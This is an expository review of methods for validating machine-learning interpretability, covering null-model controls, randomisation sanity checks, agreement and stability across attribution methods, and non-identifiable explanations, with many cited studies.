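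| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on particular neurons |

A badly chosen null can lead researchers to reject a true finding. For example, a linear probe works just as well on rotated activations, because its weights can rotate to match. If the rotated activations were the null, the probe's score would never beat it, even if the model represented the property perfectly.

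*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether swapping in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. Two controls address this. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which measures how much a probe can achieve from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish those that succeed from those that fail. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

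The null must also match the finding in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour led to conflicting claims about the circuit responsible. With circuit size held fixed, claims conflicted in 27% of pairs for real circuits and 42% for random ones. Without that control, the rates were 73% and 68%, which made real circuits look less stable than random ones. This comparison was misleading because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component, so all such circuits lead to the same claim and never conflict.

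Auditors need yet another kind of null model. A network with random weights produces gibberish, so a tool that flags nothing in it may still raise false alarms about a working model. To measure false alarms, auditors would have to run the tool on normally trained models with no hidden flaws, and it is much harder to know that a trained model has no flaws than that a random one has learned nothing.

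### What a pass or a fail is worth

Null models have eliminated plausible findings. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) screened 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. At least 15 showed large effects that vanished under strict controls. One effect was positive in all 24 comparisons but survived in none of the six subsets of the data.

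Failing this test counts against the specific claim being made, which is often narrower than it sounds. The sentiment result shows that this probe's accuracy is poor evidence that training put sentiment information in BERT's activations. It doesn't show that the information is absent, since the probe could read it from the activations. A small study can also miss a real difference between trained and random networks.

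A method can reject every null feature and still accept many matches that fail other tests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two small Pythia models and matched each feature with the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active. The researchers accepted a match if the word was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 null features they tried, which included random directions and scrambled features. They then deleted each accepted feature from the activations and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the matched word in particular. This happened for 45% of the accepted features, against 0.5% of comparable controls. The rule therefore found some real relationships, but more than half of the matches it accepted had no support from the deletion test. The share of good matches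 could be higher than 45%, because a deletion test can miss a feature whose role other parts of the network take over.

The same paper shows that researchers can test a scoring rule by giving it an empty explanation. In physics, a simplified description of a system should predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly and passed the usual test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Requiring descriptions to preserve some measurable quantities of the original system ruled out the zero description every time.

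### Objections to random networks as controls

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights can favour bad methods. A heat map scores better the more it changes when the weights change, so a method that ignored the image and returned random noise would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are also rather noisy, which may partly explain why they scored so well on the test.

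Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising weights leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. Many image networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. An accurate heat map should therefore barely change, and the test would penalise it. Similarly, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant to the output whatever happens in the layers above.

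In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each heat map marked as most important and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient. They admit that blurring creates unnatural images and that the results depend on how researchers alter them. The two tests conflict and both are imperfect, so this result doesn't vindicate guided backpropagation.

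Other critics showed that a method's result can depend on details of the experiment. Binder and colleagues cite work by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the test if researchers keep the signs of the scores. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The choice of images may therefore partly explain guided backpropagation's earlier failure, since a trained and a random network could easily produce similar maps for a photograph with one prominent object.

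Binder and colleagues don't reject the idea that changing a model's weights should change its explanation. They would use the test only to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest measuring the change only in the parts of the network that randomisation affects, although researchers would have to work out which parts those are for each architecture. These proposals are consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' aim of providing a minimal check to run before using a method.

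A more basic objection is that a random network still has an architecture, which determines how information flows through it. Adebayo and colleagues cite work showing that networks with random weights can be useful for classifying images and removing noise from them. They accept that a heat map that doesn't depend on the weights might still convey something about the architecture, but would use it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Heap and colleagues likewise allow that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple things a random network does.

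Unlike the salmon, which had no brain activity, so that any report of activity was false, the random network really did respond to the word "Stark". A researcher who said only that would have been right. The label about authority was wrong, as was any suggestion that the network had learned the feature. Whether a model has anything to find therefore depends on the claim, and researchers need to settle what they are claiming before they can choose a null model in which that claim is false.

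## Agreement between methods and stability within one

Researchers often have neither a planted mechanism nor a suitable null model for checking a claim, but they can still apply several methods and see whether the findings match. If an attribution method, a probe and an intervention all indicate that a lending model uses postcode, then either it does or all three methods are wrong in the same way. Philosophers of science call a result robust if researchers can reach it by several independent methods, because it is then unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

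### Independent routes to the same result

The ecologist Richard Levins asked when biologists could trust mathematical models that all contain false assumptions in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He suggested studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share one biological assumption. A conclusion that follows from all of them probably doesn't depend on any particular simplification, so "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he derived from three models that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and the third included genetics. By contrast, the standard equation for population growth implies that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. Levins wouldn't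 assert this as a biological fact because adding a term for predators can reverse it.

William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) explains why independent lines of reasoning help by comparing them with a single chain of reasoning. If each step in a chain has probability p of error, a chain of m steps is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^m, which is only about 60% for ten steps with a 5% chance of error each. If m independent lines of reasoning each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m, which is less than 1% for three lines that each fail 20% of the time.

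People who rely on robustness answer the regress argument by denying premise 6, that support can't be circular. They let methods support one another without certifying any of them first. The corresponding view in epistemology is coherentism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes as the view that a belief is justified by how it coheres with other beliefs.

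Agreement between methods isn't enough by itself to show that they are right, though. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses an argument by the philosopher C. I. Lewis that witnesses' agreement makes their story more probable only if each witness has some credibility apart from the agreement. Suppose two methods each pick one of ten features at random. They will agree a tenth of the time, and when they do, they will be right a tenth of the time, no better than a single guess. The credibility required can be small. If five methods with independent errors are each right only 20% of the time, a feature that all five pick is right about 86% of the time, although all five will agree only about once in 2,700 cases.

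Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, replies that coherentists can accept Lewis's requirement. They deny that any belief is justified independently of other beliefs, but they needn't deny that each witness has some credibility. That may rescue coherentism, but researchers still need some reason to think each method does better than guessing. Tests on planted mechanisms can provide that reason, and agreement between methods can then strengthen it.

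### How a shared fault changes the numbers

How much we learn from agreement between methods depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two methods are each used to identify which of ten features a model relies on, and each is right 80% of the time. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other nine features.

Suppose two methods each pick the correct feature out of ten 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and both pick the same wrong feature in 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 9, or about 0.4%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 99% of the time.

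Now suppose that a shared fault leads both methods to the same wrong feature in 10% of cases, while each is still right 80% of the time overall. Each must then be right in eight-ninths of the other cases. Both are right in 71.1% of all cases (0.9 × 8/9 × 8/9), and they agree on a wrong feature in about 10.1%.

| | How often the methods agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 99% |
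| Shared fault in 10% of cases | 81% | 88% |
| The same method under two names | 100% | 80% |

The methods agree more often when their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, so someone who saw only the first column might trust the worst pair the most. Adding more methods doesn't necessarily help. If a third method is also right 80% of the time and has the same fault, an answer that all three agree on is right only 86% of the time. The fault always makes all three agree on a wrong answer, while their other errors sometimes keep them from agreeing on the right one. A third method with the same accuracy but independent errors would raise the figure to over 99%.

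Wimsatt describes scientists making this mistake in a dispute in biology over group selection, the idea that traits can spread because they benefit a group. Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models built by biologists on both sides, and almost all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter. But in Wade's experiments on flour beetles, group selection could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions shared among the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five.

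Interpretability methods share assumptions too. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial inputs made by replacing some of the features. Slack and colleagues exploited this to get their racist classifier through audits that used both methods. One component separated artificial inputs from real ones, and the classifier discriminated only on the real ones. One method's clean result therefore did not confirm the other's, because both results came from the same flaw.

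It is harder to say in general what makes two methods independent. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish methods that rest on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods whose results are statistically independent. They argue that the first kind of independence doesn't guarantee the second, so agreement between seemingly unrelated methods can support a claim less than people expect. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, doubts that statistical independence is the right idea. He prefers an approach inspired by Paul Horwich, which counts evidence as diverse if it eliminates rival explanations. This is easier for an auditor to apply. If the worry is that LIME's finding comes from its artificial inputs, SHAP is a poor second method, and it would be better to look at how the model treats real applicants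 who differ in the feature.

### Schuster and Boge's two criteria

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn these ideas into two criteria. Explanatory robustness compares the explanations that different methods give. Explanation method robustness compares the explanations that one method gives for different cases. Each criterion has one condition that requires sameness and one that requires difference.

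In the table below, A(z) and B(z) are two methods' explanations of a case z, which consists of an input and the model's output. The function d measures the distance between two explanations, and d′ the distance between two cases. The methods may produce explanations in different forms, so φ converts B's explanations to the same form as A's, for example by drawing SHAP scores as a heat map. The other Greek letters are thresholds that researchers choose to suit the context.

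| Criterion | Sameness condition | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory robustness | d(A(z), φ(B(z))) < ε. Two methods explain the same case in about the same way. | If d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(A(z₁), φ(B(z₂))) > η. One method's explanation of a case doesn't match the other's explanation of a very different case. |
| Explanation method robustness | If d′(z₁, z₂) < α, then d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) < δ. One method explains similar cases similarly. | If d′(z₁, z₂) > β, then d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) > θ. One method explains very different cases differently. |

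The same conditions can be adapted to whole models by comparing two models instead of two cases. For example, a method that explains whole models should give similar explanations of two similarly trained networks.

The difference conditions guard against methods that agree without responding to the model. Two attribution methods that always gave the top score to the first word of a sentence would agree perfectly and satisfy both sameness conditions, but would fail both difference conditions.

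Very different cases do sometimes deserve the same explanation. Two loan applicants with little else in common may both have a recent bankruptcy. Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker version of the difference condition, which for a single method is

Pr[ d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) < Δ | d′(z₁, z₂) > β ] < λ

In words, when two cases are very different, there must be only a small chance, λ, that their explanations are nearly the same.

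Schuster and Boge hold that each method must satisfy the criterion for a single method before anyone compares it with others. Otherwise the agreement might be due to chance, or the methods might agree on a wrong explanation because none of them responds properly to the model. This order also has a mathematical reason. Suppose A's explanations of z₁ and z₂ are more than θ apart, and B's explanation of z₂ is within ε of A's. Then A's explanation of z₁ must be more than θ − ε away from B's explanation of z₂, as long as d behaves like an ordinary distance. If θ is large enough, the difference condition between methods follows from the other conditions.

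Schuster and Boge match published failures to these conditions. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the input of an image network without changing its prediction, and several kinds of heat map changed. This violates the sameness condition for a single method, if we count the shifted image as similar to the original. Rudin's nearly identical heat maps for a husky and a flute violate the difference condition. Heat maps that stay the same when researchers randomise a network's weights violate the version of that condition for whole models. Schuster and Boge think this counts against most heat-map methods, which seems too strong, since the plain gradient and GradCAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Studies in which LIME and SHAP disagree violate the sameness condition between methods.

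Meeting all four conditions doesn't rule out a shared fault, because two methods can respond sensibly to changes in the input and still make the same mistake. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. They add that existing studies show only that failing a condition damages trust, and that researchers still need to measure how strongly passing correlates with correctness. They nevertheless claim that without ground truth, consistency is in general the only way to make explanations more trustworthy. But interventions and planted mechanisms are other ways, even if their results don't always transfer.

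### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the outcome. They generally didn't compare the exact scores, which methods calculate in different ways. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

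Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and images. One measure was the fraction of features that two methods' top-k lists shared. On a network that used seven features to classify defendants' risk of reoffending, the methods agreed somewhat better on which features were in the top five than on their order. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two random sets of five features out of seven share 3.6 on average. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of all seven features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

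On images, agreement between methods depended heavily on the units they scored. LIME and a version of SHAP both scored regions of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found similar disagreement on language tasks. They compared how five attribution methods rank words, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.43 on an older kind of network and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Ignoring ties, two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 71% of the time on the older network and 55% on the transformer, compared with 50% by chance.

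Neely and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are bad. Earlier researchers had counted a low correlation with other methods against an explanation and treated a higher one as an improvement. Neely and colleagues object that no method has been justified as the standard for the rest. There may also be no correct full ranking of the words. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no fact about which is more important. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from making methods rank words that don't have an order.

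### How stable single methods are

Disagreement matters less if each method at least gives consistent results. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing the input slightly. For an input x, they searched nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

(distance between the explanations of x and x′) ÷ (distance between x and x′)

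A large value means that a tiny change to the input can change the explanation a lot. In one case, a photograph of a dog was altered so slightly that people could barely see the difference. The network's probability for the correct breed fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heat map looked very different. Most methods were unstable, and those that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were less stable than those based on gradients.

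Explanations may not always need to be stable. A lending model might judge applicants by income if they earn less than £30,000 and by debt if they earn more. The correct explanations for two otherwise identical applicants earning £29,900 and £30,100 would then differ, so a faithful method would fail Schuster and Boge's sameness condition for a single method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the need for stability depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer debugging a model may want to know about such abrupt changes, whereas a scientist who wants to learn about the world should look for what the model uses consistently.

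Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, ran a much larger study on 25 public tabular datasets, from spam emails to tumour samples. For the main test, they randomly split the data into training and test sets, fitted the models, and recorded which features each method ranked highest. They repeated this 100 times and measured how much the lists of top features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

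The lists were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. On one genetic dataset, one method scored over 0.9 for stability, while every other method scored below 0.3. That method scrambles each feature and measures how much worse a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) performs. No method was the most stable on every dataset. Methods also tended to rank features differently on the same data, although related methods agreed better.

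On most of the study's datasets, the more accurate methods weren't the more stable ones. The relationship between accuracy and stability was statistically significant on only two datasets, and on one of these it arose because the neural networks did badly at both. On breast cancer data, none of the methods for compressing the data into a few dimensions recovered the known classes, yet the groups they produced were moderately consistent from one split of the data to the next.

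Gan and colleagues fitted a new model to each split, so the instability they found may come from the models rather than the interpretation methods. Two models that predict equally well may rely on different features, especially when several explanations fit the data equally well, and a different list of important features could then be correct for each model. The instability is a serious problem either way for a biologist who wants to know which genes matter. An auditor examining one fixed model should give these figures less weight and would learn more from the kind of test that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran.

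### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, as methods applied to the two-input rule do. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) sorts many leading methods into four groups by what they are meant to measure, and argues that most of their disagreement comes from these differences, not from some methods being better than others.

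In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace disagreements between methods to five choices that users rarely see: what counts as the absence of a feature, the reference case, the path from the reference to the input, the way of generating altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. The elimination test also leaves the first choice open. Replacing an input with its average to represent its absence generally gives different scores from estimating it from the other inputs, unless the inputs are independent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a mistake, because it amounts to asking which assumptions someone prefers. That goes too far when an auditor has settled what absence means, because a method that makes the same choice can still calculate the scores wrongly.

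A related theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) concerns methods that approximate a model near one input. If no simple explanation fits the model everywhere, then any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of an input fits badly in some other neighbourhood of it. The error there is at least as large as the best simple explanation's worst error over all inputs. Two methods that use different neighbourhoods can therefore disagree even if each is accurate within its own.

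*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods for finding the training examples that influenced a language model. Methods from the same family agreed closely, but one family's results were a poor guide to another's. Methods that match words found examples with similar wording, while those that compare internal activity seemed to find examples of similar behaviour. We should therefore expect methods from the same family to agree even when the whole family is wrong for the purpose.

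*XALIGN* (2026) reports that three methods, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, gave similar accounts of how a loan's duration and amount affected predictions of credit risk. It treats this as evidence that the pattern isn't an artefact of one method, but not as proof that the pattern is correct. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate versions of Shapley values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and LIME. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that changing one method's settings can also produce disagreement. It treats strong disagreement as a warning to check further, and cautions that methods in close agreement can all be wrong.

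Few users seem to have a good way of acting on such a warning. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Users would do better to check whether the methods differ in one of the hidden choices. If they do, users can keep the one that answers their question. Otherwise, at least one method is wrong, and intervening on the model may show which.

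### Agreement that developers can produce

Two methods can also agree because someone has manipulated their outputs. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that an attribution map can be manipulated into almost any form while the prediction hardly changes, so anyone who can do this to both methods can make them agree.

Developers may also have good reasons to create agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar results. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recommends choosing a network design partly for this reason, after finding that results across methods varied by 1.3% for one image network and deteriorated by 17.3% for another. This may be sensible, since simpler behaviour may be easier to explain. But once agreement is a training target, it is weaker evidence of accuracy,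 because training could have made the methods agree without making any of them more accurate. Researchers could test this by training a model this way on a task with a planted mechanism and checking whether the explanations get closer to the known answer as they get closer to one another.

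## When the evidence fits several explanations

Sometimes two methods give conflicting explanations of a model, and both explanations pass every test that researchers have run. At least one may be wrong, but running the same tests more carefully won't show which. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, measuring the sum more precisely won't reveal either number. Statisticians would say that the two numbers aren't identifiable from the sum. A question is identifiable if only one answer fits the available evidence, apart from harmless differences such as the order of a model's features in a list.

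### Two components that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how identifiability can fail in a network with two internal components. The input x is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy x, and the output is the larger of the two copies, so the network always outputs x.

To test whether a proposed circuit is responsible, researchers commonly delete everything outside the circuit, here by setting it to 0, and check that the output stays the same. The output is still x whether they keep only A or only B, so "component A does it" and "component B does it" both pass the test.

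If only A copied the input, deleting A alone would make the output for x = 1 fall to 0. The output stays at 1 because B still copies the input, which refutes "only A does it". Deleting B alone refutes "only B does it". The table shows the outputs when x is 1.

| | Nothing deleted | A deleted | B deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What "only A does it" predicts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
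| What "only B does it" predicts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What "either is enough" predicts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who deleted one component at a time and looked only for changes in the output would make a different mistake. A and B would both seem irrelevant because deleting either one alone changes nothing, even though the output is always 0 when both are deleted.

The general lesson is to try a greater variety of interventions. Each new one can rule out explanations that fit the earlier results perfectly, and it can't add any. The deletions to try are obvious in this network, but in a large one, a pathway may replace another only on some inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

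### Choosing the questions, the candidates and the measure of error

The same paper generalises from this example by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the original. To determine which explanation is best, researchers have to choose three things:

- the questions, such as what the model would output if someone set a particular activation to 0, and how much weight each question gets
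- the explanations they will consider, such as all circuits or all linear probes
- the measure of error, D, which gives the distance between an explanation's answer and the model's

The best explanation is the one with the lowest value of

average over the questions of D(model's answer, explanation's answer)

In the two-component network, suppose that x equals 1 on half of the inputs and that D is the share of inputs on which the two answers differ. The usual circuit test uses only ordinary runs, in which nobody intervenes on the network. A richer test gives equal weight to ordinary runs, runs without A and runs without B.

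| Explanation | Error on ordinary runs | Error on all three kinds of run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component matters | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only A does it | 0 | 1/6 |
| Only B does it | 0 | 1/6 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 |

Existing methods already choose a question, a set of candidate explanations, and a measure of error, usually without stating these choices. For a linear probe, the question is which property goes with a given activation, the candidates are linear classifiers, and the error is the rate of wrong labels.

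Once researchers have made the choices, which explanation scores best is a fact about the model, not a matter of taste. People can therefore want different things from an explanation and still be right or wrong about which one provides them. Several explanations may tie, as they do for ordinary runs, and then the correct result is the whole tied set. Researchers who believe that a network really carries out one algorithm can accept all this, since they too need evidence that singles it out.

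The framework also helps diagnose a disappointing result. If even the best explanation has a large error, researchers considered the wrong kind of explanation. If the result changes from one sample of inputs to another, more data should help, but more data of the same kind won't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well.

It doesn't determine which questions to ask, so someone could choose questions that favour an explanation they already like. The paper requires only that they report the choice so that others can object.

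### An exhaustive search of small networks

Ties between explanations are very common in networks small enough to search completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried to explain the network using both strategies that circuit researchers use.

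One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. Researchers change a step of the algorithm and the matching part of the network, and check that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

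The totals count some similar explanations separately, such as two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection, or two placements of the same algorithm. More worryingly, two different algorithms each matched the network perfectly, so we can't use this test to determine how the network computes its answer.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which have to do many things with the same neurons.

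Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a large network completely, but they examined one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so if the whole network has any working circuit, it has at least that many. This is still far from a language model. They accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but say that someone would have to show why.

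### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Most use a linear map, which roughly rotates the activations so that certain coordinates represent certain variables. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and measure how often the two give the same output.

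The definition of a match doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction there is a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as there are for text and digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
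- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, an activation still contains enough information to recover the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and produce an activation that makes the network do the same. Because the map does the computing, we learn almost nothing about the network from its match with the algorithm.

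The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found such maps through training. They used Pythia language models and sentences like the one in which John gives an apple to Mary. Their algorithm checks the order in which the names appear to choose its answer. On a model with 410 million weights, their most flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, even before it began, when the weights were random. The model started to get the sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps.

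Linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely. This suggests preferring them, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the preference. They also cite growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Researchers who use only linear maps may therefore miss what a network does, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed a similar problem, that a powerful probe could succeed by memorising.

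Testing on new cases partly solves this problem. The flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when none of the names in those sentences had appeared in training. A match that depends on familiar names is poor evidence that the network carries out a general rule. Flexibility could also explain part of the result in the competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating information.

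### Interventions that open a new pathway

The danger remains even if researchers use only linear maps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden units. Units h1 and h3 copy x, and h2 is always 0. The output is 2 × h2 + h3, which always equals x. Only h3 carries the signal, because the output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 would affect it only if something changed h2 from 0.

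Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and swap in activity from a run on x = 5. Swapping h3 changes the output to 5, as expected. Now we leave h3 alone and swap an equal mixture of h1 and h2, replacing their sum with its value from the other run while keeping their difference the same. The sum rises from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, again 5. This swap looks as successful as the first, but it works by activating h2, which does nothing in an ordinary run.

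Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% means no effect and anything above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | One layer that earlier researchers thought unimportant | The main channel between layers |
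|---|---|---|
| All the activity there | −8% | 123.6% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the unimportant layer, swapping everything slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping a single direction weakened it a lot. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence by itself eliminated most of this effect, as we would expect from the mixture of h1 and h2. In the main channel the effect survived, so the method can succeed when applied in the right place.

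Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the correct answer in the three-unit network would fail the check in the last row. Some combinations of h2 and h3 cancel out in the output, so part of the h3 direction has no influence by itself. Without that part, swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the suspicious swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas their own study of another language model had accuracies of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since several components may produce the answer together.

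The objection about the three-unit network is a good one, and Makelov and colleagues note that its units exchange roles if we describe the hidden layer in rotated coordinates. The comparison with the whole layer is better evidence, but it too has two possible explanations. Either the swap opened a pathway that the model doesn't use, or it disturbed one of two active pathways in the layer that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider the second explanation implausible, partly because cancelling pathways would have to exist in so many layers. An auditor who wants to know how the model normally works has to settle this question, but someone who only wants to steer the model doesn't.

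### Feature sets of different sizes

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder choose how many features it can use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes experiments in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. They found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one, and that features in the larger one could break down into combinations of simpler features.

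Some differences between feature sets of different sizes are harmless, since a larger set can include details that a smaller one leaves out. But the differences are a problem for anyone who claims that a particular feature is the basic unit the model works with, because the claim might not hold if the researcher had chosen a different size.

Methods other than sparse autoencoders share this difficulty. Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite proofs that no method can recover hidden variables from observations without further assumptions or data. One remedy is to train on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. The sparse shift autoencoder does this and provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, it can't separate the two.

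### A theorem about attribution scores

Suppose two lending models both give an applicant with an income of £30,000 a 60% chance of approval. Both give an otherwise identical reference applicant with an income of £20,000 a 40% chance. A method that divides this difference among the inputs assigns 20 percentage points to income in both cases. Yet one model might raise the chance to 65% at £31,000 while the other lowers it to 55%, so the applicant can't learn from the score whether earning a little more would help.

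In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalised this to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

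The theorem assumes that the input in question can vary around its current value, and that some of the reference cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any two ways the model might behave inside the range, such as rising and falling, no rule that uses only the scores can tell them apart better than random guessing, because its worst-case detection rate can't exceed its worst-case false alarm rate.

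The proof covers the worst case, and the models that people train might be easier. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well each method could tell whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

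Bilodeau and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Carmichael and Scheirer, who found that SHAP came closest to the truth on models built from known functions. Carmichael and Scheirer asked how much each input had contributed to an output, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if the input changed, which is usually what a refused applicant wants to know.

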